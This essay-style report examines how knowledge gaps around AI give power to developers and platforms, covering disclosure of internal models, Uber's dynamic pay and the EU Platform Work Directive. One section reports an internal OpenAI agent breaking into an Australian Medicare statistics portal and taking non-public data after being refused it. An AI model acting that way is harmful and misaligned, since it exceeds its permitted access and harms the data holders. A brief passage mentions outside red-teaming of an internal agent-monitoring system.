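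US drug regulators see trial plans and results before a medicine goes on sale, while AI regulators mostly learn about internal models from the companies themselves. California and New York now require companies to submit confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that neither state gives officials an independent way to check them. A proposed federal law would let officials demand code and data, but that power would be of little use if they did not know which company to ask.

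It is hard to predict how much AI developers will keep from the public. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. The most common reason they gave was that a released model would also help competitors. Another was that a company cannot use the same computing power for both its customers and its own research. Those who expected public release mostly thought that companies need the revenue too badly to hold back their best products. The interviewers had invited 182 people, so those who agreed may not be typical.

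A model can be partly hidden from the public, as Anthropic's Mythos was. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development. Before releasing it, the company published detailed test results and reported a large jump in the model's hacking-related abilities. The public therefore knew roughly what Mythos could do but had no way to check.

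Charnock and colleagues want regular disclosures about every model that does sensitive work inside a developer, including models that are also on sale. These would cover four subjects:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models compare with public ones, how they score on relevant tests, and what share of the company's internal computing they use.
- **Usage:** which tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and how often an expert reviews the changes they make to the training process.
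- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors them and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it plans to do if a model behaves worryingly.

Companies would report test scores after every major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. They would publish summaries and give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outside experts. Those experts can find problems the company has missed. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

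The proposal would mainly increase what specialists know. Most people would get a summary and have to trust that someone competent had read the rest.

### A breach that Australia heard about late

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

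OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The company wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

The email came 83 days after the break-in. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI does not seem to have known about the break-in, which it discovered while looking back through billions of agent runs. It then knew for at least 29 days before Australia did. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account. OpenAI also conceded that it should have shared its first findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long", as Kobie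 (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

The government then added its own delays. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and did not see the email until the following afternoon. It took until 15 September to confirm that the portal had a weakness. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the email arrived. By then the government also had something to disclose, and its staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

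The 29 days are good evidence for premise 2. Services Australia could test its own portal, but it depended largely on OpenAI's records to learn what the agent had been trying to do. The first 54 days complicate the premise, because OpenAI had the records all along and had not noticed what was in them. A company with billions of logs can learn far more than anyone else, but only if it examines them.

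### A testing framework that the public cannot read

Even when a government gets information about AI, it may not share that information with the public. In the summer of 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before their release. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

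Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. It also wanted to know who the framework's "trusted partners" were and what legal authority the government was relying on. In September the government released 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to the AI commentator Gary Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

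The administration then declined to produce the key documents, despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the official list of withheld records. The government withheld all 60 pages in full, including the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. For the framework, it cited exemptions for classified material, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal communications.

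Any company that takes part must know at least some of what the government expects, so officials and developers both know things the public does not. Government testers might still protect the public by stopping a dangerous model, and publishing the exact tests could help a company train a model to pass them. But the public cannot judge whether the tests are strict or whether officials treat competing companies alike. There also seems to be little reason to keep the legal basis for the reviews secret.

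### Which secrets have a good reason behind them

Developers have serious reasons for keeping some information secret. Detailed descriptions of a model's safeguards can help criminals get around them, and details of the company's computer security can help thieves steal the model. Charnock and colleagues add that if one company revealed it was moving much of its computing power into automated research, others might rush to do the same. User logs contain private conversations, and publishing them would harm many of the people transparency is supposed to protect.

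These reasons justify less secrecy than companies sometimes suggest. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies disclose how they guard their main model against theft. Anthropic and Google are among the eight, though both cite security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators. The researchers think that disclosure at this level reduces security little, if at all. Companies can also publish totals and categories while protecting privacy. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million conversations with its Claude models without publishing the conversations.

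Companies also have motives for secrecy that have little to do with protecting the public. Copyright holders are suing several developers, which gives companies a reason to say as little as possible about their training data. Publishing the results of risk tests could help injured customers sue. Meta has said that it withholds the mix of data behind its Llama 2 model for competitive reasons. Only IBM and Writer disclose how much water they used in training, although it is hard to see how a criminal could exploit that information.

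### Whether the gap is closing

People outside the companies learn a lot from what developers publish. Many releases come with a system card, a document that describes the model and the tests its developer ran. OpenAI's own review revealed the Medicare break-in, and most of what the public first knew about Mythos came from Anthropic. But the developer usually decides what to publish and when, as the 29 days in August and September show.

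AI also helps ordinary people learn. People who cannot afford a lawyer or a statistician can ask a chat assistant to explain a contract or a system card. This may well reduce the advantage that Cen and colleagues call expertise, although an assistant can be wrong in ways a beginner will not notice. It does less to reduce the other six advantages, because an assistant cannot explain a document its user cannot access.

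Wan and colleagues built an AI agent to search for disclosures by the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found information on 13 indicators per company that the human team had missed, while the team found more than the agent on eight. That is impressive for a task that had taken experts weeks, but experts still had to sort the relevant finds from the irrelevant ones.

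Most of what the agent added was public but scattered information about how companies distribute their models and deal with users. It added at most one indicator per company on training data and computing power. The agent ran on Claude 4, made by Anthropic, one of the six companies it was investigating.

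## How knowing more gives power over others

Premise 3 claims that what developers and deployers know gives them power over other people. Their knowledge matters to the threat model only if this is true. Akerlof's used-car example showed that knowledge does not always give power. Companies that find people work through an app, usually called platforms, are a good test of the premise because they keep detailed records on every worker and use software to set pay.

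### What counts as power

Social scientists have never agreed on a definition of power. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, begin with the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined it as any chance of imposing one's will on others despite their resistance, whether that chance rests on money, force, knowledge or anything else. In 1957 the American political scientist Robert Dahl proposed a definition that was easier to test, in which one person has power over another to the extent that he can make her do what she otherwise would not.

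Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that powerful people can also stop a matter from coming up for decision at all. Matthew Crenson later described such a case in Gary, Indiana, a steel city that adopted clean-air rules in 1962, thirteen years after neighbouring East Chicago. Gary depended on one company, U.S. Steel, which hardly took part in the debate, but its reputation was enough to make others hesitate. In 1974 Steven Lukes added another kind of power, the ability to shape what people want, so that they accept an arrangement as natural and never think of objecting.

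These accounts differ on whether the company behind a navigation app has power over the drivers who use it. Suppose most drivers in a city use the same app, and it shows each of them the fastest route. The company has power over them by Dahl's definition, because they turn into streets they would otherwise have passed. But a stranger who gives good directions also has power by that definition, which suggests that it is too broad. The company has little power by Weber's definition, because a driver who dislikes the route can ignore it.

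Now suppose the company wants to reduce traffic on a crowded bridge. It sends one driver in ten over a different bridge, which takes four minutes longer, and still labels the route "fastest". Those drivers would refuse if they knew. The company can divert them because only it can compare the travel times, so here its power does come from the knowledge gap. It still has power over the diverted drivers even if the detour is good for the city, as it may be if the other nine drivers save more than four minutes between them.

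People who live near the second bridge get the extra traffic, whether or not they use the app. No public body votes on the app's routes, so the residents' complaint never reaches an agenda, which is the problem Bachrach and Baratz described. Lukes's kind of power is harder to find here, because the app does not change where anyone wants to go.

### Power that nobody uses

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if they never do. One of his examples is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave still has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit uses the word "domination" for this exposure to another's unchecked power to interfere.

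A credit bureau could put people in a similar position. Suppose its director is honest and careful, her scores are accurate, and she corrects mistakes as soon as someone writes in. But every lender follows her scores, she can change the formula whenever she likes, and no court or regulator can review what she does. On Pettit's account, even though she has harmed no one, she dominates everyone who needs a loan, because they all depend on her remaining honest.

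Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the director will almost certainly never abuse her position, people are nearly as free as they would be if she couldn't. This is a serious objection, but opacity weakens it. An applicant who cannot see how the bureau works has no good way to estimate how likely abuse is, because an honest director and one who quietly marks down her critics would both send him a number without reasons.

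Power can change how people behave even when no one uses it. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes research in a dozen countries in which platform drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because they thought refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. If drivers don't know how much a refusal counts, the cautious choice is to assume it counts a lot.

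Pettit's remedy is a check that the people affected can rely on, such as a court or a right of appeal. SCHUFA had considerable power over OQ, but courts could overrule it, so it dominated her less than the imaginary director dominates the applicants. That check was weak, though, because it took five years.

### A proposed index of power

Kim and colleagues want to measure power over AI in roughly the way other researchers measure how democratic a country is. Their AI Power Disparity Index would describe each relationship between two groups, starting with academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. It uses four dimensions from Dahl. Bases are the resources one side could draw on, such as data or money, which have no effect by themselves. Means are the ways of using those resources. Scope is the range of the other side's actions that using them can affect, and degree is how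 much it changes the probability of each action.

Trip records would be a base of a ride-hailing company's power over a driver, and pay offers would be a means of using it. The scope of that power would include which trips she takes and when she works. If a warning about her rating raised her chance of accepting a short trip from 40 to 70 percent, the degree of power would be 30 percentage points. The design also includes what each side gives up by exerting the power or going along with it.

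This way of dividing up power helps with premise 3, because it treats knowledge as only a base of power. A researcher might know as much about a driver as the platform does but cannot change her pay.

Kim and colleagues propose the index but report no results from it. They recommend that experts from all four groups choose the indicators through repeated rounds of surveys and interviews. They conclude that the technology sector is gaining power relative to the other groups, but they infer this from broad trends such as growing private investment in AI. They also limit the index to "episodic" power, meaning power that someone exercises. The index could therefore list the honest director's resources but would probably miss her domination of borrowers until she exercised it.

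### What a platform gains by knowing each driver's minimum

A small model shows how knowledge can give power over pay. Four drivers can each make one trip, and each trip's passenger pays £16. The least the drivers would accept is £6, £8, £10 and £12. These minimums depend partly on fuel and time, and partly on what else the drivers could earn and how badly they need money.

If the platform has to offer every driver the same rate, it pays £10, because that rate leaves it with the most money. At £6 one driver works and the platform keeps £10. At £8 two drivers work and it keeps £16. At £10 three work and it keeps £18. At £12 all four work, but it keeps only £16. At the £10 rate, the driver who would have worked for £6 gets £4 more than she would have accepted, and the one who would have worked for £8 gets £2 more, so the drivers gain £6 in total. The fourth driver stays at home, and one passenger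 gets no ride.

A platform that knows each driver's minimum can offer exactly that amount. If drivers accept an offer equal to their minimum, all four work, and the platform pays out £36 of the £64 in fares and keeps £28. The equivalent practice with customers is to charge each buyer the most they would pay, which economists call perfect price discrimination.

Real companies are more likely to have rough knowledge. If the platform can tell only which two of the four drivers will work for less, its best choice is to offer those two £8 and the others £12.

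| | One rate for all | Rough knowledge | Exact knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay offered to the four drivers | £10 each | £8, £8, £12, £12 | £6, £8, £10, £12 |
| Trips | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Platform keeps | £18 | £24 | £28 |
| Drivers' gain | £6 | £4 | £0 |
| Total gain | £24 | £28 | £28 |

Better knowledge increases the total gain, because a passenger values the fourth trip at £16 and the driver would accept £12. Exact knowledge also gives all of the gain to the platform. Of the extra £10 that the platform keeps, £4 comes from the new trip and £6 from the drivers. Under rough knowledge, the two cheaper drivers each lose £2 compared with the single rate, while the driver with a minimum of £10 gains £2.

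The platform has power over the drivers even though nobody forces them to accept. The first driver now does the same trip for £4 less than before, against her wishes, and the platform can get the outcome it prefers because it knows she won't refuse. The people with the lowest minimums will often be those with the fewest alternatives, so a platform that pays this way takes the most from the drivers who can least afford it.

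Much of the platform's power in the model comes from setting the price. Even with a single rate, it kept £18 of the £24, because the drivers could only accept or refuse. Knowledge helps whoever makes the final offer. If the drivers could name their own prices and knew what the passengers were paying, they could ask for nearly £16 and keep most of the gain.

### What happened to Uber drivers' pay

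Uber used to pay its British drivers a fare based on time and distance, minus a fixed share that was at first 20 percent and later 25. *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's report for the Trades Union Congress, quotes a London driver who used to calculate his exact pay in a spreadsheet. In early 2023 Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, and the rest of the UK seems to have followed by that summer. Its software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately. Both depend on the place, the time, the chance that someone cancels, and other factors Uber does not disclose. Uber also removed fares from drivers' weekly reports and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid.

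In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined the effects without Uber's permission. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps drivers use their legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, and the researchers had to work out what was in them. Fifteen drivers helped decide what to measure. The dataset covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

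The table gives the main results for pay. The hourly figures compare the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but do not subtract costs such as fuel and insurance. The earlier figure for Uber's share of the fare, its "take rate", is the fixed commission.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for jobs | £22.20 | £19.06 |
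| Hourly pay, not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median take rate | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's mean take rate | 25% | 25% |

The two hourly figures differ because Uber pays drivers only while they are on their way to a passenger or carrying one. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a broader definition of working time, which includes waiting with the app on. Hourly pay fell by 14 percent under the broader definition and by 3 percent under Uber's.

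Dividing one figure by the other suggests that drivers spent about 60 percent of their working time on jobs before the change and about 53 percent after it. If that share had stayed the same, pay would have fallen only to about £21.50, so longer waits account for roughly four fifths of the fall. Binns and colleagues also found that in most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for the next job than carrying passengers. A platform can cause longer waits without knowing much about its drivers, simply by recruiting more of them, since waiting drivers cost it almost nothing.

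The University of Oxford's summary of the research, *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse*, reports that Uber's take rate rose to 29 percent but omits that this figure is a median and that the mean did not change. Uber had told reporters that its share was stable, which was true of the mean.

Uber's average take rate, the percentage of each fare it keeps, can stay the same while its share of the total money rises. If Uber takes £1 from a £10 fare and £12 from a £30 fare, its take rates are 10 and 40 percent, which average 25 percent, but it has kept £13 out of £40, or 32.5 percent. The researchers found that Uber took a higher percentage of more expensive trips, sometimes over half. On some other trips, it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. For each hour of driving, the amount Uber kept before its other costs rose from £8.47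 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24, though the pandemic makes the earlier period an imperfect comparison.

Drivers complained that they could no longer tell what a trip would pay. Binns and colleagues tested this by training statistical models on one year's trips and using them to predict pay in another. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, far worse than guessing the average. The researchers conclude that the knowledge drivers had built up over the years may have stopped being useful.

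The researchers' own figures give some reason for doubt. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, which would be surprising if pay had stopped following any earlier pattern. Uber changed how it recorded fares and commission in February 2022, so part of the collapse may come from the records. A model trained on trips from 2023 scored 0.89 on trips from 2024. Pay had apparently settled into a pattern that drivers could learn again, although a single driver has far less data than the researchers had.

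Among 114 drivers with records for the whole period, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before. Average pay across all 114 drivers fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper describes this drop as larger than the one in the full sample, but its own figures show that it was smaller, so it is more certain that pay fell than by how much.

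### Uber's reply and the limits of the study

Uber rejected the study. "We do not recognise the figures in this report," a spokesperson said, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop* (2025). The company said its UK drivers had earned over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from a year earlier, and that every driver gets a weekly summary showing how much went to Uber. Neither point contradicts the main findings. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or drivers work longer hours, and a weekly summary does not show Uber's share of a particular trip.

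The sample is a bigger problem. It covered only 258 of the roughly 100,000 drivers in the UK, and all of them had signed up with an organisation that campaigns against Uber's pay system. Drivers with a grievance were probably more likely to join. The sample was fairly close to other drivers in age and sex, but that does not show their pay was typical.

The study also cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of other changes in 2023, including changes in passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers. Binns and colleagues acknowledge this.

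The results don't show whether Uber pays each driver the least that driver will accept, because the study has no data on the minimum each driver would take. Some evidence suggests that it does. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company's focus was on offering "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' past behaviour. But this could also mean offering a driver who is heading home a trip in that direction.

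Drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more of the jobs they were offered, perhaps because they spent less time waiting. This fits the model poorly, because if Uber paid each driver the least they would accept, those who accept almost anything should do worst. A proper test would compare the pay Uber offers a choosy driver and an undemanding one for the same trip at the same moment. Uber could easily run that test, but outsiders would have to recruit pairs of drivers and record every offer.

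The study gives premise 3 limited support. Uber changed how it set pay, stopped showing drivers the fares, and began taking larger shares of expensive trips. This power depended on a knowledge gap, since drivers could not see Uber taking more. The fall in hourly pay is weaker evidence, because most of it came from time spent waiting.

### What limits the power of a better-informed platform

Several things can stop a platform from profiting from what it knows. The next table covers the same four drivers, and in every case the platform knows their exact minimums.

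| Situation | Pay for the four drivers | Platform keeps | Drivers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | £6, £8, £10, £12 | £28 | £0 |
| Legal minimum of £10 a trip | £10, £10, £10, £12 | £22 | £6 |
| Drivers jointly refuse less than £12 | £12 each | £16 | £12 |
| A rival offers every driver £13 | £13 each | £12 | £16 |

All four drivers work in every case, so the total gain is always £28 and only its division changes. The legal minimum leaves the drivers with the same £6 as the single rate of £10, but the fourth passenger still gets a ride. At least in the model, then, a legal minimum can keep the benefit of better knowledge without letting the platform take everything.

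A rival limits the platform most, because once it offers a driver £13, what she would accept without that offer no longer matters. Even if the rival knows just as much about the drivers, two platforms competing for the same driver each have a reason to offer slightly more than the other, until pay gets close to the £16 fare. This works only if the rival has enough passengers and the two do not coordinate. One driver Sharp interviewed, who had worked for Uber for almost nine years, said other apps had come and gone and he had "no option" but Uber.

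The drivers in the model can quit whenever they like, so the platform has to pay them their minimums, but they get no share of the gain beyond that. To get more, they need a better alternative. Office workers may have a related problem if AI systems collect what they know and make them easier to replace. Gausen, Mitra and Lindley (2024) suggest this in *A Framework for Exploring the Consequences of AI-Mediated Enterprise Knowledge Access* but do not measure it.

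Collective bargaining can work even against a platform that knows every driver's minimum, because the drivers decide together. But individual pay makes organising harder. Sharp argues that unions have no wage rate to negotiate over if every job has its own price. The platform also knows which drivers it could tempt to break a joint refusal. It could privately offer £11 to the driver who would work for £6, and she would give up a £5 gain for every trip she turned down.

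Software can also penalise people who act together, whether or not anyone intended it to. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo's scheduling system, which gave riders worse access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

A minimum hourly wage would do little for Uber's drivers if it ignored waiting time, because waiting accounted for most of their lost pay. Regulators can also act against particular uses of software. Simet and Bacciarelli report that the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

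### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is the most ambitious legal limit so far. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. The directive explicitly treats software that prices individual jobs as an automated decision-making system, so it covers the kind of pay-setting that Uber introduced in Britain.

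Several of its rules narrow the knowledge gap. A platform must tell workers which kinds of data and which main parameters its software uses, how much each parameter counts, and how their behaviour affects the result. It must inform them before making changes that affect their working conditions. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that the software made or supported, and talk to a contact person with the authority to discuss it.

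Other rules limit what a platform may know about its workers. It may not collect data on them while they are off duty, process their private conversations or emotional state, or try to predict whether they will join a union or take collective action. These bans would make it harder to estimate how desperate someone is. But a platform can still learn a great deal from which offers a driver accepts and refuses during working hours, and the directive does not ban setting pay individually for each worker.

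It also changes what a platform can do with its knowledge. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, the law must presume the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees are normally entitled to a minimum wage, so the presumption could matter more to many drivers than the disclosures, much like the £10 floor in the model.

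EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver, cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight that had not even published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. Germany's upper house had asked the government for a draft, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026).

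Workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until it becomes national law, so most of the 43 million cannot yet rely on the new rules. Some have older protections. Spain has presumed platform workers to be employees since 2021 and Belgium since 2023, according to the law firm Littler. Malta and Cyprus also have laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already meet parts of the directive.

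The European Commission responded on the day by urging governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take them to court. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for being late with a directive on whistleblowers. But Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions warn some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. The drivers in the Oxford study will have to wait for a British law because the UK has left the EU.

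## Why cheaper knowledge can centralise control

A minicab office used to rely on a dispatcher who knew the drivers, the streets and the regular customers. Uber now sets drivers' pay across the UK with its own software. According to Premise 4, AI causes more shifts like this, concentrating knowledge and control in few hands. Economists have long had good reason to think that such shifts are limited.

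### Why Hayek wanted decisions to stay local

In the 1930s, economists debated whether a central board could run a whole economy. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner thought it could, as long as it had enough information to set prices and production targets. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could get that information.

Much of what people need to know in business is, in Hayek's words, "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle this week. This knowledge is scattered among many people and soon goes out of date. A central board would have to work from statistics instead, which lump together things that differ in place or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. Hayek concluded that planners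 have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices provide enough of that information. If a source of tin dries up, or someone finds a new use for it, the price rises. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin, and hardly any of them need to know why.

Hayek's argument about efficiency also has implications for power. He pointed out that others can benefit from a person's local knowledge only if that person makes the decision or cooperates with those who do. The minicab dispatcher could ask for a raise because the office could not easily replace what she knew.

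### How AI could move decisions to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning knowledge that used to stay in people's heads into data a company can store and copy, and by letting a headquarters process far more information at once. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now work this out from its till records. A learned model can also use individual records without lumping them together, which weakens Hayek's complaint about statistics.

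A café chain with a headquarters and two local managers illustrates their model. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so it matters who owns each café. A manager who owns hers can carry on alone if she falls out with headquarters, so she has good reason to spend time learning what the neighbourhood likes. If headquarters owns the café, she would leave with nothing, so she has less reason to make the effort.

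Suppose first that the café manager cannot pass her knowledge on to headquarters. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning the café, because it cannot run it well without her, and its ownership gives her less reason to learn. The managers should therefore own the cafés, which is Hayek's conclusion restated in terms of ownership.

Once the knowledge can be transferred, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge needed to run it. Which arrangement is better then depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort when headquarters directs both cafés together. At λ = 1 there is no gain, and at λ = 1.5 the effort is worth 50% more. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the effort's value, before any coordination gain, that the manager could get without headquarters. It ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

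Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the income using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It gives each party the average of what they would add if the parties joined the business one at a time, in every possible order. In half of the orders, a given manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what she can do alone. In a sixth, she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third, she arrives last, and ownership of the cafés doesn't affect what her effort adds.

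Let v be what her extra effort earns when she works with headquarters and only her own café is involved. Leaving out the part that stays the same, her reward for the effort is:

- λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés.
- v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns her own.

The first is larger when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. Headquarters also has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership yields more in total above this threshold. If a manager alone could get a fifth of the value (α = 0.2), the threshold is 1.6.

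### What happens when headquarters can process more

A larger chain has N local managers, and headquarters may not be able to keep up with all of them. Its central processing capacity, K, is the number of cafés it can coordinate at a time. Central ownership then yields more if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

With ten cafés and α = 0.2, the second bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. The threshold for λ is about 2.49 if headquarters can coordinate only five cafés (N/K = 2) and about 1.24 if it can coordinate all ten. The table gives the threshold for a chain of ten cafés.

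| Cafés headquarters can coordinate (K) | No local autonomy (α = 0) | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00 | 6.22 | 8.06 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.49 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.61 |

The managers are equally good at their jobs in every row, so headquarters can remove the case for letting them run their own cafés just by buying better software.

The formula probably exaggerates how much capacity matters. In it, the manager's work with headquarters adds nothing at a café that headquarters owns but cannot coordinate, whereas a real café would go on selling coffee. If such cafés kept their ordinary value, the threshold for K = 5 and α = 0.2 would be about 1.49, and more capacity would still favour the centre, but by less.

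Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership can yield more even when λ is below the threshold, for instance if headquarters' own investment is especially valuable. A λ of 2 in the K = 5 row therefore doesn't show that the managers should keep their cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no estimates of λ, α or K for a real company, so the model shows the direction of AI's effect but not its size.

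The conditions also concern efficiency, not fairness. Suppose two independent cafés and their supplier make €240 a day between them, of which the managers keep €145. If the supplier took over both cafés and the total rose to €270, this would count as an improvement in the model even if the managers now kept only €130. In the model, all three parties agree on who owns what at the start, so the managers could demand a payment for giving up their cafés. But if an employer has already used a manager's till records to learn what she knows, she may have nothing left to offer in return for such a payment.

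### Why the opposite could happen

Knowledge can also move outwards. Goldfarb's published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that much of a franchise's hard-to-explain knowledge is at headquarters, in areas such as marketing and supply chains. The franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. If AI can teach a restaurant owner to forecast demand and manage stock as well as a big chain does, she may no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also cites an experiment in which individuals using AI did as well in an innovation challenge as teams without it.

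Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow this way, but expect the centre to keep its advantage where the branches depend heavily on one another. This seems right for a chain that has to move stock between hundreds of shops, but much less so for a restaurant that buys its vegetables locally.

Goldfarb's other example is the online marketplace. Amazon and Shopify provide logistics, payments and data analysis to millions of small sellers, who still make their own business decisions. This does decentralise the choice of products. But Uber's drivers also decide when to work, and Uber was still able to change how it paid them. A marketplace's owner can leave some decisions to participants while keeping the ones that determine how much they earn.

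There are also limits to what the centre can learn. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that people still do better than AI in some rare cases with little data, and that local staff may react better when conditions change rapidly. Laws can also keep decisions local, for example by blocking mergers, restricting how companies pool data, or requiring a licensed professional to decide. People may also prefer a human judge. The two economists expect the technical limits to matter less as AI improves, which makes the legal ones more important.

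In a 2023 column that Khaleej Times reprinted, the economist Daron Acemoglu took Hayek to imply that even an all-powerful language model could not capture dispersed knowledge. But he worried that markets might no longer keep knowledge dispersed, because the companies leading AI development are in the business of centralising information.

### Evidence from shops

Mrs. Fields Cookies, a biscuit company, is a good example of decisions moving to the centre. In the 1980s, it built a system that gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, when to call in extra staff and even when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder Debbi Fields said in 1987. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in the same year. By 1991, its software was generating each store's restocking orders, and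 central managers decided what the store would sell.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to the growth of large American retailers. Shops that weren't part of a chain accounted for about half of retail sales and employment in 1977 but only a third in 2007. The four largest retailers' market share rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent today. They cite other research showing that companies that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow, mainly by selling more rather than hiring more people.

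Nearly all of this predates modern AI. Mrs. Fields had its system decades before ChatGPT, and Brynjolfsson and Seth Benzell had already made much the same argument about older information technology in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2018). The 2025 paper's one example of a language model running a business is an experiment in which Anthropic let its model manage a small shop, which failed to make a profit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to future research to find out whether companies that adopt AI go on to centralise their decisions.

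Another weakness of the retail figures as evidence for premise 4 is that a chain can win customers by buying cheaply in bulk, whoever decides what its shops stock. Only the Mrs. Fields and Walmart cases clearly show local managers losing the power to make decisions. The Mrs. Fields system was an expert system, which is software that follows written rules, so the company's staff could, in principle, have read it from beginning to end. A company can therefore centralise control without opaque software, though opacity may make that control harder to challenge.

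### Market share, inputs and decisions

A company can have a large share of the market, own things that others need, or control decisions without doing the other two, though people often conflate the three when they argue about concentration in AI. Uber's drivers typically provide their own cars, for example, while Uber sets their pay. Café owners might likewise own their premises but have to follow instructions from the franchise's app. They would then bear the risk of a decision somebody else made. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model leaves out this case because it assumes that whoever owns a café also controls it.

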